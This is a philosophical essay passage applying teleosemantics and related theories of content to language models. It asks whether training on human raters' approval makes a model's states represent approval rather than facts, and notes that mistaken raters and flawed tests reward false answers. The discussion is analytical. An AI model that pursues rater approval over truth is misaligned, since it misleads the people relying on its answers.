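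With the desire's content settled, Papineau can define truth much as Whyte did. A belief that guides someone who wants water is true in the conditions that ensure they get water, whether or not the water helps them survive. This also lets him explain lucky success. Suppose a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. Its thirst has fulfilled its function, but its belief hasn't, because the belief's function was to direct the monkey to water in the stream.

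Specific functions also help determine what a frog's state represents when it snaps at a fly. Papineau now thinks the state represents a fly, because it belongs to the system for catching prey, and a fault in the frog's digestion is not a failure of that system. He once accepted that the content was indeterminate between a fly, a stomach filler and a source of nutrients, since catching a fly is useful only if the frog swallows it, digests it and eventually has young.

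Papineau needs sources of function other than genetic selection, because no gene was ever selected for giving people a desire for a new iPhone. Learning is one, since it can preserve a state because of that state's effects. Another is Millikan's idea that a mechanism can pass functions on to the new things it produces. A honeybee's dance shows other bees the direction and distance of nectar. A dance can represent a place that no bee has danced for before, because selection favoured the whole system of dances. An account of a language model's beliefs needs something similar, because the model's developers never trained it on a new log that it reads as a coding agent.

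### Whether the past matters when the present is the same

Someone who believes there are lobsters in a bay sets traps there and, if the belief is true, catches lobsters. Papineau thinks we attribute content mainly to explain successes of this kind. But the explanation would work just as well for Swampman. Success theorists conclude that selection may explain why there are creatures with beliefs, but that it is no part of what it is to have a belief.

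Some defenders of teleosemantics accept that Swampman has no beliefs. Biologists decided that whales aren't fish, although people used to think they were, and a good theory of representation may likewise justify rejecting a few intuitions. Papineau now prefers to present teleosemantics as a discovery about what representation is in the actual world, like the discovery that water is H₂O, so an imaginary Swampman doesn't count against it. He concedes that teleosemantics would be false if a Swampman turned up, but he finds it incredible that such a complex and useful structure could arise by chance.

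He is right about large networks. Even a network with a thousand weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, has 2^16,000 possible settings, or about 10^4,816. But a toy network with five weights that can each take 16 values has only 1,048,576. If a researcher sets the weights of five million such networks at random, at least one will almost certainly be an exact double of a trained one, though nobody will have selected it for anything.

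Papineau should probably say that a network with five weights is too simple to represent anything. But then the trained network represents nothing either, and the double gives us no reason to think that history makes the difference. He also argues that nobody can work out how a complicated device operates without asking what its parts are for. He gives the example of a watch, which we could define without mentioning a watchmaker, but we would gain nothing by doing so. This argument is weaker for artificial networks than for brains, because researchers can change any weight and observe the effect.

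### Training as a kind of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a language model's states to be about the world. The states must carry information about things in the world, and a selection process must have given them the function of carrying it. They don't claim that models that meet these conditions have beliefs, or even minds.

Carrying information is the easier condition to meet. A language model's only contact with the world is through text, but the people who wrote it had direct contact with the world. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, yet we can think about it because others have told us about it.

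Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stages of training to satisfy the selection condition. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of replies and prefer the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. States that help the model give accurate answers survive training because they carry information about the facts, so carrying that information becomes their function. The model can still make mistakes, just as a heart can fail to pump even though pumping is its function.

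They argue more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in some areas. There are far more ways of describing the world than facts to describe, so a network can be more efficient if it tracks the facts. Suppose a model has to predict statements about the distances between 1,000 towns. Memorising every distance would take 499,500 numbers, but a map with two coordinates for each town takes only 2,000. Their best real example is the Othello network, whose internal representation of the board helped it predict legal moves. They think that pre-training gives states this sort of content only in limited domains, because most text isn't constrained by strict rules.

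Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider a network that has only learned to predict text, but whose weights happen to match those of a fully trained chatbot. On their view, it has whatever content pre-training can provide but lacks the content the chatbot got from human preferences. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that such a minor stage of training could make the difference between having content and lacking it, since that stage isn't what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, and that some simple animals have states with content. Grindrod would rather ask what a model's words mean. The words could get their meaning from the language people already speak, even if nothing inside the model is about the world.

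### What the raters selected for

The judges in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example reward the truth, but real judges can only reward what they believe is true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, applies teleosemantics to the same models and reaches a less favourable conclusion. It argues that the features of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs. It adds that a system may not need to represent the world to understand it.

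Papineau's account shows how this could happen. Suppose R is the state that makes a chatbot give a certain answer, and B is that answer. If training kept R because its answers won approval, then the effect E is approval, and the condition C is whatever ensures that the answer wins approval. So R represents that the rater will approve. Success semantics assigned the same content to the system that labelled crates to please its rater, so considering the history of a system trained this way doesn't change the content assigned to it.

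The monkeys' false alarms don't affect what the eagle call means, because they never helped a monkey. The rater's mistakes are different, since a false answer that the rater accepts earns as much reward as a true one. If the raters in training were sometimes wrong, those occasions helped to select the state too.

In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that this undermines the comparison with animals altogether. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry whatever anyone thinks about it, but a language model that gets something wrong loses reward only if a person notices. Cojocariu concludes that the model is connected to the world only through its raters.

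Human selection doesn't always have this result. Shepherds bred sheepdogs by judging them, yet a sheepdog's perceptions are surely about sheep, not the shepherd's opinion. The shepherds could see whether the sheep were in the pen, so their choice of dogs depended on what had happened to the sheep. The result therefore depends on what the selection was based on, not on whether a person did the selecting. When a program runs a model's code and rewards it for passing tests, the reward depends on how the code behaves, although a flaw in the tests can distort training much as a mistaken rater can. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images and movements as well as text. Some of these systems' states survive training because they help a robot change its surroundings as intended.

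Cojocariu would probably not accept this answer, because he thinks an organism can be connected to the world only through encounters that it feels and that matter to it. If he is right, language models fall short because they lack experience, and a better history of selection wouldn't help.

### The same weights from two graders

Two networks can have identical weights and different pasts without a coincidence as unlikely as Swampman. Suppose they start with the same weights and train on the same maths problems in the same order. A teacher marks one network's answers, and a program that works out each solution marks the other's. The teacher makes no mistakes, so the networks get the same rewards and, if the software makes the same random choices, end up with the same weights.

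The teacher also believes that 0.999… is less than 1, but this never came up in training. When asked about it afterwards, both networks reply that the numbers are equal. If selection gave the states in the teacher's network the function of winning her approval, that network's reply comes from a false belief about what she will accept, while the other network's identical reply comes from a true belief about numbers. This difference between them is hard to believe, and it wouldn't help us predict anything that either network does.

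A teleosemanticist can try to avoid this result by looking at why the teacher approved. She ticked the answers because they were right, so perhaps training selected for right answers in both networks. In the crates example, however, the rater approved because of a sticker. This seems the best defense of the appeal to history, and it fits the sheepdogs. But reward usually comes at the end of a chain in which a fact leaves evidence, the evidence convinces a rater, and the rater approves. We have to decide which link the state was selected to track. Papineau's rule for the frog was to choose the most immediate thing the system is supposed to achieve, which for a chatbot in training looks like approval.

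A network's history adds to what we can learn from its weights by giving us a standard by which some of its outputs are mistakes. But if training selected for approval, that standard may be the wrong one.

### Other sources of function

One answer is that a model's states got their functions before any rater saw its output. If a state came to track the truth about some subject because that helped the model predict text, fine-tuning might only make use of that existing state. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a penguin's flippers don't have the function of flight, although selection once favoured its ancestors' forelimbs for flying. On theories that base function on recent selection, fine-tuning could likewise replace a state's earlier function. Pre-training also rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes, so it supports this answer best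 in cases like Othello, where every list of moves obeys the rules.

Another answer is that a state can have more than one function. Papineau discusses people who overestimate their social standing and are more enterprising as a result. If natural selection favoured this mistake, their belief has the function of boosting confidence, which it performs only when it is false. But it also has the function of guiding them towards what they want, which requires it to be true. Someone who enters a popularity contest for the $100 prize won't get the money if they are wrong about their popularity. Papineau takes the belief's content from its role in guiding action. We could treat a chatbot the same way if some of its training had rewarded it for acting on the facts, such as by writing code that works. If only raters' approval ever selected the state, there is no other function to appeal to.

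*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, makes a more radical proposal. It does without "etiological" functions, which come from a thing's history, and argues that an AI system's functions come from what people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained to do something else. Whatever a part of the network does to help answer them is that part's function, even if nobody knows about it. Similarly, the ancient Romans wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and certain minerals made it last by forming tiny plates that resist fracture. Forming these plates was therefore the minerals' function, although no Roman could have known it.

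On this view, it doesn't matter whether the raters were often wrong. If a company uses the network to find out which crates are safe, a state that helps it do so by carrying information about safety is about safety. That state misrepresents when it occurs for an unsafe crate. The network that got its weights by chance can also have content once somebody uses it. The proposal also suits interpretability researchers, who generally want to know how a model performs its current task and why it sometimes fails.

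The idea that a system's states get their content from how people use it is less convincing as an account of what the system itself believes. A fuel gauge represents the level in the tank because we use it that way, but we don't think the gauge believes anything. If a shop stopped using a chatbot to inform customers and started using it to flatter them, the contents of its states could change even though its weights and its answers to any given question stayed the same. The abstract is about representation in artefacts and doesn't offer a theory of belief, so this objection applies only to someone who wants to turn it into one. Functions that come from human intentions also can't explain how content arises in the first place, because intentions already have content.

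### What a system would learn from its errors

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, explains a state's content by looking to the future rather than to its learning history. He begins with a dilemma for Dretske. On Dretske's strict definition of information, a state indicates something only if the state never occurred without it during learning. This gives the state a fairly definite content, but unrealistically requires that the learner never made a mistake while learning. If a high probability is enough, the learner can make mistakes, but too many properties qualify as the content. The state that makes a bird peck might have indicated a housefly, a fly, prey and a small dark moving speck, each to some degree. All of them correlated with food to some extent, so learning doesn't determine which one is the content.

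Buckner's solution is to ask how the learner responds when its predictions fail. A state represents whatever the learner tends to track better over time as it corrects its errors. Someone who bites into a wax apple is surprised, and afterwards looks more carefully at fruit. If they keep learning this way, they will get better at recognising apples, not things that merely look like apples. So their idea was about apples all along, even when they applied it to the wax one.

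This makes the past less important. Swampman would be just as surprised by the wax apple and would learn the same things from it, so he can have thoughts about apples from the start. Theories that require a history of learning also let him acquire content, but only after he has learned something. A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, suggests that his thoughts might mean nothing at first and then quickly gain meaning as his brain improved them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give their chance network content.

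For a chatbot that is still learning, the answer depends on what counts as an error. If it changes only when a rater disapproves, it will get better at predicting raters, and by an extension of Buckner's theory its states are about their approval. If it makes predictions about the crates and learns when one falls unexpectedly, its states are about the crates. But Buckner's theory is about learners that test their own predictions, so it may not apply to a system that changes only when someone else scores it.

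Most networks in use have frozen weights, so their errors don't change them. What such a network would learn if training resumed depends on who resumed it. Suppose a company plans to train one copy of a model on customers' ratings next month and another on test results. The copies have the same weights and the same past, but they would learn to track different things. If this future learning determined what the copies represent now, someone could change what a copy represents today by changing next month's schedule. Buckner can reject this conclusion because he ties content to an agent's own ability to detect its mistakes, and the company sets the schedule.

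A system with frozen weights can still correct some mistakes within a session. When a coding agent's change fails after the log appeared to show that the tests had passed, the agent can check the log's date, rerun the tests and stop relying on old logs for the rest of the session. It then tracks more accurately whether the tests pass, which is some reason to say that its earlier state was about the tests rather than the log. By the same standard, none of the three Othello networks has a state about D4, because none of them does anything to detect its mistakes. Buckner also allows for simpler kinds of content that come from natural selection or basic learning. Those would give the trained network and its copy a state about D4, but not the network that got its weights by chance.
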